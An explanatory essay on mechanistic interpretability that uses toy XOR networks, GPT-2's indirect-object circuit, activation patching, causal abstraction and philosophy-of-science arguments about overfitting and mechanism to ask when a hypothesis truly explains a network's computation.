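# When a Mechanistic Interpretability Hypothesis Explains a Model Rather Than Merely Fitting It

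## What a mechanistic hypothesis claims about a network

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that studies how neural networks compute their outputs. Engineers design the training procedure, but nobody writes the steps by which the trained network completes a sentence or recognises a face. Those steps arise during training and are spread across a large collection of numbers. Researchers try to work back from these numbers to an algorithm that a person can follow. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines behavioural study, by contrast, as treating the network as a black box and looking only at which outputs go with which inputs.

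*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) points out that researchers already have all the low-level causal facts about a network, since they can read and change every number in it. They still lack a description in terms of concepts and steps, and such descriptions are easy to invent. For example, there are several sensible ways to add two numbers, and researchers cannot tell from a network's correct sums which of them it uses, if any. A proposed algorithm may therefore fit, meaning that it agrees with the observations a researcher used to form, tune or select it, and still misdescribe how the network gets its answers.

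### A network small enough to read

XOR, or "exclusive or", takes two inputs, A and B, each of them 0 or 1, and gives 1 when exactly one of them is 1. This network computes it:

h₁ = max(0, A + B)
h₂ = max(0, A + B − 1)
output = h₁ − 2h₂

The units h₁ and h₂ are neurons, and together they form a hidden layer, a group of units that operate in parallel between the input and the output. The multipliers, such as the −2 in the last line, are weights. Training normally sets them, and they are the same for every input. The values of h₁ and h₂ for a particular input are activations. On the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11, h₁ is 0, 1, 1, 2 and h₂ is 0, 0, 0, 1, so the output is 0, 1, 1, 0. Any output above 0.5 counts as a 1.

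It is natural to read this network as running the formula (A OR B) AND NOT (A AND B). The neuron h₁ is above zero when at least one input is 1, h₂ is above zero only when both are, and the output subtracts one from the other. But a second formula, (A AND NOT B) OR (B AND NOT A), has the same truth table, and a different network suits it:

g₁ = max(0, A − B)
g₂ = max(0, B − A)
output = g₁ + g₂

| A | B | A OR B | A AND B | A AND NOT B | B AND NOT A | XOR |
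|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two formulas agree on all four possible inputs, so we cannot distinguish them by a network's outputs, but at least here we can use its activations. In the network that adds its inputs, 01 and 10 produce identical hidden activations, so that layer cannot hold the value of A AND NOT B, which differs between them. In the network that subtracts, 00 and 11 produce identical hidden activations, so that layer cannot hold the value of A OR B or of A AND B, since both differ between 00 and 11.

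Trained networks are seldom this easy to interpret. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. If the activations in one of those layers differ on all four inputs, some rule can recover every column of the table from them, so a researcher can read the same layer as holding the parts of either formula. Showing that the network runs one formula and not the other requires further evidence.

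### Language models and the indirect object task

Most work in the field concerns language models, nearly all of which are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of activations, called the residual stream, for each token's position. Each layer adds its output to these activations. A layer's attention heads each compute how much weight to give every earlier position and copy over part of the information there. Its multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, works on one position at a time, much like the hidden layer of the XOR network. After the last layer, the model turns the final position's activations into a score, called a logit, for every token that might come next. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that interpretability researchers have studied heavily, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each.

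A list of activations is a point in activation space, which has one axis per neuron. A direction in this space is a fixed weighting of the axes, and several directions span a subspace. The output of the first XOR network, h₁ − 2h₂, measures the activations along one direction. It gives XOR, which a cut-off on either neuron alone would not. Researchers look for directions because single neurons in trained networks often respond to several unrelated concepts.

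Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced indirect object identification (IOI), now a standard test case, in *Interpretability in the Wild*. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should predict "Mary". The team built such sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of them, GPT-2 small gave the indirect object a higher logit than the subject 99.3% of the time, and the average difference was 3.56. This logit difference is the usual measure of the behaviour. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) used a stricter measure in *MIB*, checking whether the model's single most likely continuation was correct. On their own version of the task, GPT-2 small was right 92% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) says researchers still use IOI partly because the answer is a single token, which makes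 success easy to score.

Three steps are enough to do the task: find the names in the sentence, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one left over. Wang and colleagues proposed that GPT-2 small carries out these steps in a circuit of attention heads. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections responsible for a behaviour.

### Changing activations on purpose

Finding information in a network's activations does not show that the network uses it. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II*, compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. A good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but the pond does nothing with the word. To find out what information a network uses, researchers interfere with the network.

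The simplest interference is ablation, which removes a component's information by overwriting its activation. Zero ablation replaces the activation with 0, mean ablation with the component's average over some set of inputs, and resampling with its value on another, randomly chosen input. The choice can change the result even in the XOR network, where h₂ is 0 on three of the four inputs and 1 on the fourth. On the input 01, zero ablation of h₂ leaves the output at 1. Mean ablation sets h₂ to 0.25, a value it never takes, and the output becomes 0.5, exactly at the threshold. Resampling leaves the output at 1 in three draws out of four and changes it to −1 in the other. *The Hydra Effect* (2023), a study of how language models compensate for damage, makes the general point that mean ablation inserts an average activation, whereas resampling averages the effects of many different ones.

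Wang and colleagues rejected zero ablation for IOI because zero is an arbitrary value and later components may depend on an earlier component's usual activation. They instead replaced activations with their averages over sentences containing three unrelated names. These averages preserve the grammar and the fact that a name should come next, but remove information about which name occurred twice.

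Activation patching is more selective because it picks out only components that deal with the difference between two prompts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the procedure. The researcher runs the model on one prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on a second prompt while overwriting chosen activations with the saved ones, and looks at how the output changes. For example, one prompt might be "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", and the other the same text with the second "John" changed to "Mary". Patching between these prompts locates components that carry the identity and position of the indirect object. If the researcher instead changes the names but keeps the pattern of repetition, patching locates components that carry the names themselves.

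The direction of copying also matters. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a component that becomes active only when two earlier components are both active. Copying one correct activation into a failing run repairs nothing, because the other is still wrong, while copying one wrong activation into a working run breaks it. If either earlier component is enough by itself, the results reverse. A patch that has no effect is therefore weak evidence that a component plays no part.

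### Algorithm, location and encoding

A mechanistic hypothesis specifies an algorithm, locates its steps in the network, and gives a rule, called an alignment map, for translating activations into the values of the algorithm's variables. For the XOR network that adds its inputs, the algorithm is (A OR B) AND NOT (A AND B), with the OR located in h₁ and the AND in h₂. The alignment map translates 0 as false and anything higher as true in both neurons. Méloux and colleagues require these parts to be consistent, meaning that translating the activations and then taking a step of the algorithm must give the same result as letting the network compute and then translating.

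Researchers can choose each of these claims after looking at the data, including the claim about which algorithm the network runs. Méloux and colleagues listed 56 formulas of limited depth, built from AND, OR and NOT, that all compute XOR. Nobody can draw up such a list for a language task, so the candidates are whatever algorithms researchers happen to think of.

Researchers can also search for the location in a network that best fits their hypothesis. Mueller and colleagues tested whether language models carry the one when they add two-digit numbers. They ran each model on sums such as "17 + 25", but replaced the activations that supposedly hold the carry with those from a run on a sum such as "30 + 47". Nothing carries in the second sum, so a model that works as proposed should now answer 32 instead of 42. The team tried every layer and a few token positions. For Meta's Llama 3.1, they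 report that the best method gave the predicted answer in 54% of such swaps when averaged over layers, and in 65% at the best layer. Some of that gap may exist because the model holds the carry in a particular place, but searching many places will also raise the top score by luck.

Encoding is the least visible of the choices. The neuron h₁ takes the values 0, 1, 1 and 2. If 0 means false and anything higher means true, it represents A OR B. If 1 means true while 0 and 2 both mean false, it represents XOR, and a researcher could propose that the network computes XOR at h₁ and the output merely copies the result. The two interpretations apply different rules to the same weights and activations. Large models offer far more freedom, because the rule may pick out any direction or subspace. Barez and colleagues give the example of a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing requests.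 Finding such a direction does not show that it is the only way the model represents refusal, or that it captures the whole representation.

When researchers choose a hypothesis after seeing the data, its agreement with those data is weaker evidence for it. Choosing this way is ordinary scientific practice and does not make the hypothesis wrong. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) complain that researchers in the field have regularly mistaken hypotheses for conclusions.

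### Four achievements

The proposal that h₁ already holds XOR is useful because it succeeds in some respects and fails in others. It reproduces the network's outputs on every input. It also predicts activations, in the sense that h₁ is 1 when XOR is true and 0 or 2 when it is false. A researcher who only observed the network running would find no error in the proposal.

Predicting the effects of interventions is harder. If we run the network on 11 but give h₁ the value it has on 01, the output is 1 − 2 = −1, which counts as 0. The hypothesis that h₁ holds the finished answer wrongly predicts an output of 1. The hypothesis that h₁ computes OR and h₂ computes AND correctly predicts that the swap makes no difference, because A OR B is true on both inputs. It also correctly predicts the outcome of every other swap of a single neuron's activation between two inputs.

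Describing the computation that the network performs is a further step. Millière and Buckner say that a mechanistic explanation identifies the parts of a system, their causal interactions, and the organisation by which they produce the behaviour. When a network has only two neurons and a few weights, anyone can check such a description against all of it. In a large model, researchers can test only some interventions, at places and on inputs they choose, and several hypotheses may predict all of the results. Méloux and colleagues found many incompatible explanations that passed the standard tests on one small XOR network. Interventions can also put a network into states it never enters on its own. For example, running the network on input 00 while setting h₂ to the value it takes on input 11 makes A AND B true while A OR B is false, a combination that no input can produce.

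Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decision-making as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals. This definition presupposes knowledge of the mechanisms, so we still need a way to tell when a hypothesis provides it. If a hypothesis correctly predicts a network's outputs, its activations and the effects of interventions, when is that good evidence that it also describes the network's computation? And how much of the agreement comes from researchers' freedom to choose the algorithm, location and encoding to fit the results?

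## Fitting and explaining in the philosophy of science

Choosing an algorithm, a location and an encoding to fit a network's activations is like the older, simpler problem of drawing a curve through measured points. Suppose someone hangs ten weights from a spring and plots how far it stretches under each. The points scatter around a straight line because every measurement contains some error. A line, y = a + bx, misses most of them. A quintic, which adds terms in x², x³, x⁴ and x⁵, can pass closer. Its best fit is never worse than the line's, since setting the four extra coefficients to zero gives the line. But it gets closer partly by fitting the errors, which will be different in the next set of measurements.

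Philosophers call the question of how much fit to give up for a simpler curve the curve-fitting problem. In 1994, Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober offered an answer from statistics. Norton (2012), in *Simplicity in Model Selection*, remembers it as a revelation, because philosophers had supposed that weighing simplicity took unusual insight, but anyone could apply this rule mechanically.

### A price for each parameter

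The rule rests on a result that the statistician Hirotugu Akaike published in 1973. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) gives it in the following form. A model is a family of curves, such as all straight lines, and its adjustable parameters are the numbers that pick out one curve from the family. First find the curve in the family that makes the observed data most probable. The estimate of how accurately it will predict new data is then

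log Pr(data | best curve) − k

where k is the number of adjustable parameters. The first term, the log-likelihood, measures fit. (Statistical software usually multiplies the whole score by −2, so that lower is better.)

The line has three parameters (a, b and the amount of scatter around the line), and the quintic has seven. Suppose the line's log-likelihood is −20 and the quintic's is −18. The quintic fits better, making the data about 7.4 times as probable. But subtracting the number of parameters gives the line a score of −20 − 3 = −23 and the quintic −18 − 7 = −25, so we should expect the line to predict better.

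A model with one parameter shows why the penalty is exactly one unit per parameter. Someone estimates a length, the model's only parameter, by averaging several measurements whose typical error is known. The average always fits those measurements at least as well as the true length does, and its log-likelihood is higher by half a unit on average. On a fresh set of measurements, the old average does worse than the true length, again by half a unit on average. The fit therefore overstates predictive accuracy by one unit for each parameter. By the same reasoning, four useless parameters should raise the log-likelihood by about two, which is all the quintic gained.

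A curve overfits when it follows the errors in the data more closely than a good theory would. Akaike's correction for overfitting assumes plenty of data, and it concerns new data from the same source as the old. It therefore doesn't guarantee that a curve fitted to a spring's stretch under light weights will hold for weights heavy enough to bend the spring out of shape. The number of parameters also doesn't always show how badly a model will overfit, since some models fit noisy training data exactly and still predict well. According to *What is overfitting* (2021), this "benign" overfitting is puzzling only to someone who expects simpler models to generalise better.

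### Prediction and accommodation

A theory accommodates an observation that a scientist used in forming the theory, and predicts any other observation it implies. In the nineteenth century, William Whewell argued that a theory could not predict a surprising result by chance, while John Stuart Mill thought that such successes should impress only the ignorant. Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, used Akaike's result to work out when each is right.

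They imagine two scientists who end up with the same data. Penny Predictor forms her theory from the first part of the data and then predicts the rest accurately. Annie Accommodator sees all the data before she forms hers. If the two propose the same theory, it makes no difference who predicted what, because the evidence is also the same. It also makes no difference if the theories differ but we can calculate and compare their Akaike scores. Penny's success matters when we do not know what the theories are, or how the scientists arrived at them. Annie may have overfitted, and her good fit does nothing to rule that out. If Penny had overfitted the first part of the data, her theory would probably have predicted the second part badly.

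The history of a hypothesis usually matters in interpretability research. Researchers can read each other's hypotheses, but they have no agreed way to count the adjustable parameters in a claim like "these heads find the repeated name", so they cannot simply compare scores. Researchers who measure description length are trying to fill this gap. It is therefore worth knowing which observations a team used to choose its hypothesis and which it collected afterwards.

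A hypothesis formed after seeing the data can still be strongly supported by them. The philosopher Deborah Mayo gives the example of averaging a class's exam scores and then proposing that number as the class average. This hypothesis comes entirely from the data, yet it could hardly have better support, because a wrong average would not have fitted. Mayo contrasts this with a study that compared a large number of infant experiences, such as weaning and toilet training, with later traits such as nail biting. Some strong correlations were likely to turn up by chance, so a researcher who picked them out afterwards would have something to report whether or not any of the connections were real. If each of twenty independent comparisons between unrelated variables has a 5% chance of looking significant, there is a 64% chance that at least one will.

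John Worrall's version of the distinction, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, applies quite directly to neural networks. Worrall divides a theory into a core claim and the free parameters it leaves open. The core claim of the wave theory of light is that light is a wave, and the theory leaves open the wavelength of the yellow light from a sodium lamp. A physicist can calculate that wavelength from the bands that appear when the light passes through two slits. The bands support that wavelength if there is independent evidence for the wave theory, but by themselves they give the theory little support. A further experiment with one slit can support both the theory and the wavelength, because the wavelength is already fixed.

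When Mueller and colleagues looked for the carried one in two-digit addition, their core claim was that the model carries, and the layer and token position were free parameters. If the model does carry, the score at the best layer indicates where the carry probably is. The score supports the core claim only to the extent that it exceeds the best score the same search would have found in a model that adds some other way.

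### Accurate prediction without a mechanism

A theory can avoid overfitting, predict new observations accurately and still leave the mechanism unknown. The standard example in philosophy is a set of equations for the action potential, the brief electrical pulse that travels along a nerve fibre. Sodium ions rush into the fibre and raise its voltage, and potassium ions then flow out and bring it back down. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations for these flows, based on experiments in which they held the membrane of a squid's giant nerve fibre at a series of fixed voltages and measured the current:

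I = C dV/dt + g_K n⁴ (V − E_K) + g_Na m³h (V − E_Na) + g_L (V − E_L)

Here I is the total current across the membrane, V is the voltage and C is the membrane's capacity to store charge. The remaining terms cover potassium, sodium and a small leak of other ions. Each g is the greatest ease with which those ions can cross, and each E is the voltage at which their net flow stops. The quantities n, m and h lie between 0 and 1 and change at rates that depend on the voltage. For n the rule is

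dn/dt = α(V)(1 − n) − β(V)n

Because n enters as a fourth power, raising it from 0.4 to 0.8 makes it sixteen times easier for potassium to cross.

Hodgkin and Huxley picked the fourth power because it roughly reproduced the delay before potassium starts to flow. They remarked that a fifth or sixth power might have fitted better, but not by enough to justify the complication. This is the same trade-off between fit and complexity as in Akaike's rule. They then used the equations to calculate the travelling pulse, which they had not fitted. Its calculated speed was 18.8 metres per second, compared with a measured speed of 21.2. In Hitchcock and Sober's terms, this was a real prediction and good evidence against overfitting.

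Hodgkin and Huxley nevertheless denied that it was evidence for a mechanism. They had pictured n⁴ as the chance that four charged particles in the membrane are all in the right place to let potassium through. But they thought that equations of a very different form could have described their recordings equally well, and would probably have predicted the action potential as well. Craver agrees with them in *Physical law and mechanistic explanation in the Hodgkin and Huxley model*. The equations use laws of physics and chemistry, and one can derive features of the action potential from them, but Craver holds that deriving these features is not enough to explain them.

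Craver (2006), in *When mechanistic models explain*, uses the case to distinguish several ways a model can be useful without explaining. Some models summarise data, as the fourth power does if we treat it only as a convenient shape for a curve. Others are sketches that cover gaps with filler terms. "Encodes" and "processes" are often filler terms, including in papers about neural networks, where they can stand for a step that nobody has described. How-possibly models, such as the four imagined particles, show how a mechanism could produce the phenomenon, whereas a how-actually model describes the mechanism that does produce it. Biologists began to get a how-actually model of the action potential when they found that ions cross the membrane through protein channels and worked out how the channels open and close.

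David Kaplan and Carl Craver turned this into a general requirement in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience* (2011). In a model that explains, the variables correspond to parts of the mechanism or their properties, and the dependencies between variables correspond to causal relations between those parts. The Hodgkin-Huxley equations now meet this requirement only in part. Potassium channels turned out to have four subunits that respond to voltage, so n⁴ matches the channel's structure. For sodium channels, the equations treat opening (m) and shutting off (h) as independent, but later experiments showed that the channels mostly shut off after they have begun to open. Both variables have a counterpart in the channel, but the equations still predict the pulse well while leaving out a causal relation between those counterparts.

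For a network, an alignment map meets the first half of Kaplan and Craver's requirement. The proposal that h₁ already holds XOR failed the second half, because the output does not depend on h₁ as the proposal requires.

### Explanations that leave detail out

Other philosophers think that Craver asks for too much. Levy argues in *What was Hodgkin and Huxley's Achievement?* that the equations leave out the molecules on purpose. The equations explain the behaviour of the whole cell as the combined result of many small events, which requires knowing how many channels are open but not how each one is built. Weiskopf makes a similar case for psychology in *Models and Mechanisms in Psychological Explanation*, arguing that some models of how people recognise and categorise objects meet the normal standards for explanation although they do not correspond to a breakdown of the brain into components.

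In *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*, Ross rejects Kaplan and Craver's requirement because some questions are about what different mechanisms have in common. Neurons with quite different ion channels can fire in the same pattern. A full account of one neuron's channels would not explain why the others behave alike, but a mathematical model that keeps only the shared features might.

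More detail does not always make a better explanation. Millière and Buckner point out that a whole language model could be written as a single enormous mathematical function, but this complete description would be useless for explaining why the model behaves as it does in a particular context. They find it equally unhelpful to say that a language model just predicts the next token, since this only restates what needs explaining.

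These arguments do not justify every hypothesis that fits, because omitting a detail is different from getting something wrong. The claim that h₁ computes A OR B ignores the difference between an activation of 1 and an activation of 2, which is harmless for predicting XOR because h₂ corrects for it. The claim that h₁ holds the finished answer is just as abstract, but it is false. Levy's defence of the equations likewise depends on there being many channels whose combined effect the equations describe. So a mechanistic hypothesis may be as coarse as its purpose allows, but the causal relations it asserts have to exist in the network.

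### What counts as an explanation of a network

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, extend this debate to neural networks and count an explanation as mechanistic interpretability if it is model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable. A model-level explanation concerns the network itself rather than a larger product that also writes prompts or calls other software. An ontic explanation refers to things that exist in the network. A causal-mechanistic explanation follows the process from cause to effect without gaps, and a falsifiable one makes predictions that could fail.

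Their everyday examples show how an explanation can meet one condition and miss another. Saying that a pen fell off a desk because the aether pushed a bottle into it gives causal steps, but the aether does not exist. Saying that a cube is heavy because it consists of tungsten atoms refers to real atoms but gives no causal steps. A hypothesis about a network can fail in the first way by naming a variable that the network does not have, even if the proposed algorithm runs correctly.

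Ayonrinde and Jaburi also separate two meanings of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's own. Their formal definition compares the explanation's activations for each layer with the network's actual activations over a chosen set of inputs.

That definition is too weak on its own. The hypothesis that h₁ holds XOR satisfies it if a researcher decides to read an activation of 2 as false. A wrong hypothesis can therefore match the activations on ordinary inputs, because the researcher can choose the encoding. Elsewhere in the paper, Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that an explanation should also be faithful to the network's causal structure at each stage. This stronger requirement rules out the XOR hypothesis, and checking it requires interventions.

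They also believe that there is something definite to be faithful to. They argue that each network has only one ur-explanation, their term for an ideal account of its behaviour in terms of its own learned structures. To support this they adapt an argument for scientific realism, that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least roughly true. The argument is weakest where several incompatible theories succeed equally well, as Méloux and colleagues found with their small XOR network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper about statistics in the field, is more pragmatic. It treats an explanation as a simpler stand-in for the network, which a researcher builds to answer a chosen range of questions and judges by how well it supports prediction and control. By this standard the Hodgkin-Huxley equations explained a good deal in 1952.

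In practice the two positions are closer than they sound. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that how precise an explanation should be depends on its purpose, and that someone who must guarantee a system is safe needs more precision than someone who wants to nudge its behaviour. For choosing between explanations, *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) includes a score with the same form as Akaike's, log accuracy minus complexity. Anyone who wants to control a model must also ask how it responds to interventions, and a stand-in with the wrong causal relations will predict some of those responses incorrectly.

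### Exact measurements and narrow tests

The comparison with curve fitting is imperfect in one important respect, because the quintic went wrong by fitting measurement errors, and measurements of a network contain almost none. Ayonrinde and Jaburi stress how unusual such exact access and perfectly repeatable experiments are, as if a biologist could watch and adjust every molecule in a cell.

This does not protect them from choosing the wrong hypothesis. The XOR network has no noise, and a researcher can test it on every possible input, yet both formulas for XOR fit its outputs perfectly. Cleaner measurements could not distinguish the two formulas, and neither could Akaike's rule, which corrects for the part of a fit that comes from noise.

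Chance still affects results from a language model through the selection of prompts. GPT-2 small has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which allows more than 10⁷⁰ different prompts of fifteen tokens, so researchers always work with a sample. An attention head may matter for some prompts and not for others, and in a small sample it can look important by luck. If someone tests all 144 heads and accepts any result with at most a 5% probability of arising by chance, about seven heads will pass even if none matters. This is close to ordinary measurement error, and the usual remedies work, such as using more prompts and setting a stricter threshold when making many comparisons.

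*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* classes such cases as estimation error and distinguishes them from three other problems. The best explanation of the permitted kind may still fit badly, several incompatible explanations may fit equally well, or the quantity researchers measured may not be the one their claim is about. More data of the same kind solves none of these. In Akaike's formula, the penalty k stays fixed as the amount of data increases, while any real difference in fit grows. With a million prompts, a penalty of four hardly matters. The formula will then favour whichever model best predicts prompts of that kind, regardless of how narrow the kind is.

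Hypotheses about networks are also far more flexible than a quintic. There are about 2 × 10⁴³ ways to choose a subset of GPT-2 small's attention heads as a circuit, even before specifying what each head does or how its activations encode information. Researchers can limit this freedom by restricting the kinds of explanation allowed, for instance by permitting only simple encodings. They can also test more widely, using interventions and prompts for which the remaining hypotheses predict different results.

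Indirect object identification shows why the second remedy matters. One hypothesis is that GPT-2 small discards any name that occurs twice and outputs the one left over. A rival is that it finds the giver and outputs the other name. Both predict correctly on every sentence of the usual form, where only the giver's name occurs twice, so testing more of these sentences would not distinguish them. In "Mary and John went to the store, Mary was thirsty, and John gave a drink to", both names occur twice. The first rule has no name left to output, while the second still gives "Mary".

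## Flexible methods that find an explanation in any network

Testing a hypothesis on more prompts and more interventions helps only if a wrong hypothesis can fail the tests. Sometimes a wrong hypothesis can't fail, because researchers may choose any encoding they like. Hilary Putnam gave an extreme example in 1988, when he argued that every ordinary physical object, including a rock, runs every program of a certain simple kind. He was attacking the idea that having a mind consists in running the right program, since that would mean a rock has a mind.

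### Programs in a rock

Putnam's programs were finite-state automata, machines with a fixed set of states and a rule for which state follows which. In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, Chalmers (1996) illustrates Putnam's argument with a rock between 12:00 and 12:07 and an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B. In seven minutes the automaton goes through ABABABA. Signals from the rock's surroundings keep altering it, so it is never in the same physical condition twice. Each minute therefore has its own set of physical conditions, s₁ to s₇. Putnam defines a as "s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇" and b as "s₂, s₄ or s₆". The rock then goes through abababa, as the automaton requires, and similar definitions would match it to any other automaton of this kind. Putnam chose the encoding after seeing what the rock did, much as someone can interpret h₁ as XOR by deciding that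 an activation of 2 means false.

Chalmers objects that an automaton's rule covers what would happen as well as what did. If the automaton's state A leads to B, the rock must go from the corresponding state a to b however it got into a, and even if its surroundings had been slightly different. The rock must also have states for any part of the program that this run never reached. Putnam's definitions guarantee neither, because they match only a trace, the record of a single run. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defends only the weaker claim that every open system implements the trace of a program over a limited time, but matching a trace shows only that the program fits that run.

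Chalmers then shows that his own demand is too easy to meet. For an automaton without inputs, a clock supplies a reliable sequence of states, and a dial with many settings supplies the states that the run never reached. Automata with inputs and outputs are harder to match, because the next state depends on the input. But an object that always gives the right outputs still meets the demand if it has a dial and an input memory, a part that goes into a different state for every possible sequence of inputs. Suppose one machine answers 0 to every number, and a second works out whether the number is prime and then answers 0 regardless. If the first machine also keeps a list of its inputs, a philosopher can use the list to work out which state the second machine would have reached and label the first machine's state accordingly. The definition then counts the first machine as testing for primes,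 although it only stores its inputs and answers 0.

To rule this out, Chalmers requires structure inside each state. The program's state becomes a list of components, each with its own region of the physical system, and the regions must interact as the program specifies for every combination of values. A false implementation could still pass if every component kept a record of all the others. With three components, the records would triple in length at each step and be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as long after 100 steps, so no real object could store them. Chalmers thinks that even an imaginary object that could store them should not count as an implementation. He suggests requiring a uniform causal mechanism behind each step rather than a long list of special cases, but leaves open how to define "uniform". He also warns against dropping the requirement for separate regions, because the extra structure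 constrains nothing if each component's value can depend on the whole system through an arbitrary mapping.

### Matching interventions on a network and an algorithm

Causal abstraction applies a requirement like Chalmers's to neural networks. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network when matching interventions on both have matching effects. The standard test case, hierarchical equality, comes from psychology. Someone sees two pairs of objects and should answer "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. Two circles followed by a star and a moon should get the answer "no", because only the first pair matches. In symbols, the task is (x₁ = x₂) = (x₃ = x₄). The obvious algorithm computes E₁, whether x₁ equals x₂, and E₂, whether x₃ equals x₄, then answers "yes" if they agree.

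The following network does the task if each x is 0 or 1. It is a simplified version of one in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025).

u₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
u₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)
u₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄)
u₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃)
v₁ = max(0, u₁ + u₂ − u₃ − u₄)
v₂ = max(0, u₃ + u₄ − u₁ − u₂)
output = v₁ + v₂

An output of 0 means "yes" and any higher output means "no". A natural hypothesis is that u₁ and u₂ together encode E₁, with both at 0 meaning true, and that u₃ and u₄ encode E₂ in the same way.

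Activation patching can test this. In causal abstraction it is called an interchange intervention, and its two inputs are the base and the source. For example, the base could be 0011, where both pairs match and the answer is "yes", and the source could be 1011, where the first pair differs. In the algorithm, copying E₁ from the source makes it false while E₂ stays true, so the answer changes to "no". In the network, copying u₁ = 1 and u₂ = 0 into the run on the base makes v₁ equal to 1 and raises the output to 1, so the network also answers "no". Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such swaps on which the algorithm and the network agree. Here it is 100%. If we instead place E₁ in u₁ alone, IIA falls to 66%, because u₁ is 0 both when the first pair matches and when x₂ is larger than x₁. Guessing would score 50%.

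Trained networks rarely store each variable in its own neuron. Suppose a layer has two neurons, p = E₁ + E₂ and q = E₁ − E₂, where the variables E₁ and E₂ are 1 when true and 0 when false. Copying either neuron from another run disturbs both variables. But p + q = 2E₁ and p − q = 2E₂, so rotating the axes by 45 degrees puts each variable on its own axis. The alignment map φ is a reversible function that produces new coordinates like these. To swap E₁, the researcher applies φ to the activations from the source and base runs, copies the coordinates assigned to E₁ from the source to the base, reverses φ to recover ordinary activations, and runs the rest of the network.

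Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds φ by training it. The researcher first fixes the algorithm, the layer and the number of coordinates for each variable, then uses the algorithm to compute the correct answer for thousands of swaps. The network's weights stay frozen while gradient descent adjusts φ until the swaps produce those answers. The final score is IIA on new pairs of inputs. In the original version, φ could only be a rotation. Geiger, Harding and Icard report that a rotation was enough to find the equality algorithm in a trained network where a search for suitable groups of whole neurons had failed.

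DAS trains φ only to make the outputs right, so we need to know how much of a high IIA score φ could produce by itself. Many researchers instead treat a high score as conclusive. For example, *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026), which uses DAS to study how language models choose pronouns, says that high IIA means the model faithfully implements the hypothesis.

### A map that always exists

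If the alignment map φ is unrestricted, it can account for all of the agreement between an algorithm and a network. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that for any algorithm and any network that meet five conditions, some alignment map gives perfect agreement on every interchange intervention.

The first condition is that the possible inputs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, which is true of text and of images made of pixels with a limited range of colours. The second is that the network is injective, meaning that no two inputs give the same activations in any layer, so every layer preserves all the information about the input. Sutter and colleagues proved that a transformer with random weights almost certainly has this property, ignoring the rounding of numbers in a real computer. The small equality network above lacks it, because the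 inputs 00 and 11 both give u₁ and u₂ the value 0, so no map could find x₁ itself in that layer.

The third condition, surjectivity, is that at every layer, each possible answer has some setting of the activations that makes the network score it above all the others. Some language models have tokens that can never score highest, though this seems to be rare in practice. The fourth is that the network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the order the algorithm computes them, with at least one spare neuron in every layer. The last is that the network solves the task on every input.

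To see why a suitable map must exist, suppose a network has the same 16 inputs as the small one, but different activations for each. The inputs can be numbered 1 to 16, and φ can give input 5 the coordinates (5, 5), input 12 the coordinates (12, 12), and so on. The first coordinate stands for E₁ and the second for E₂, and a list records whether each is true for each number. Copying the first coordinate from input 12 into the run on input 5 gives (12, 5), which no input produces, so the map's designer can choose which activations it stands for. The designer looks up E₁ for input 12 and E₂ for input 5, works out what the algorithm would answer, and picks activations that make the network give that answer. Surjectivity guarantees that such activations exist. There are 240 mixed pairs like this one, and each gets its own activations. If the base and the source are the same input, the swap changes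 nothing, and the network's answer is already correct.

The full proof allows infinitely many inputs and several layers. It works because a coordinate can be any real number, and there are more real numbers than inputs, so the designer never runs out of values.

In this construction the map carries out the whole algorithm, and the network only turns the chosen activations into an answer. Geiger, Harding and Icard recognise the theorem as a stronger version of Putnam's argument. It also closely parallels Chalmers's argument, because a layer with different activations for every input is an input memory, and a network that solves the task has the right outputs. Chalmers's defence was to give each component a separate region, but φ is allowed to mix the whole layer before dividing it up. The records also don't need more room than the universe has, since a real number can hold unlimited digits.

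### Alignment without ability

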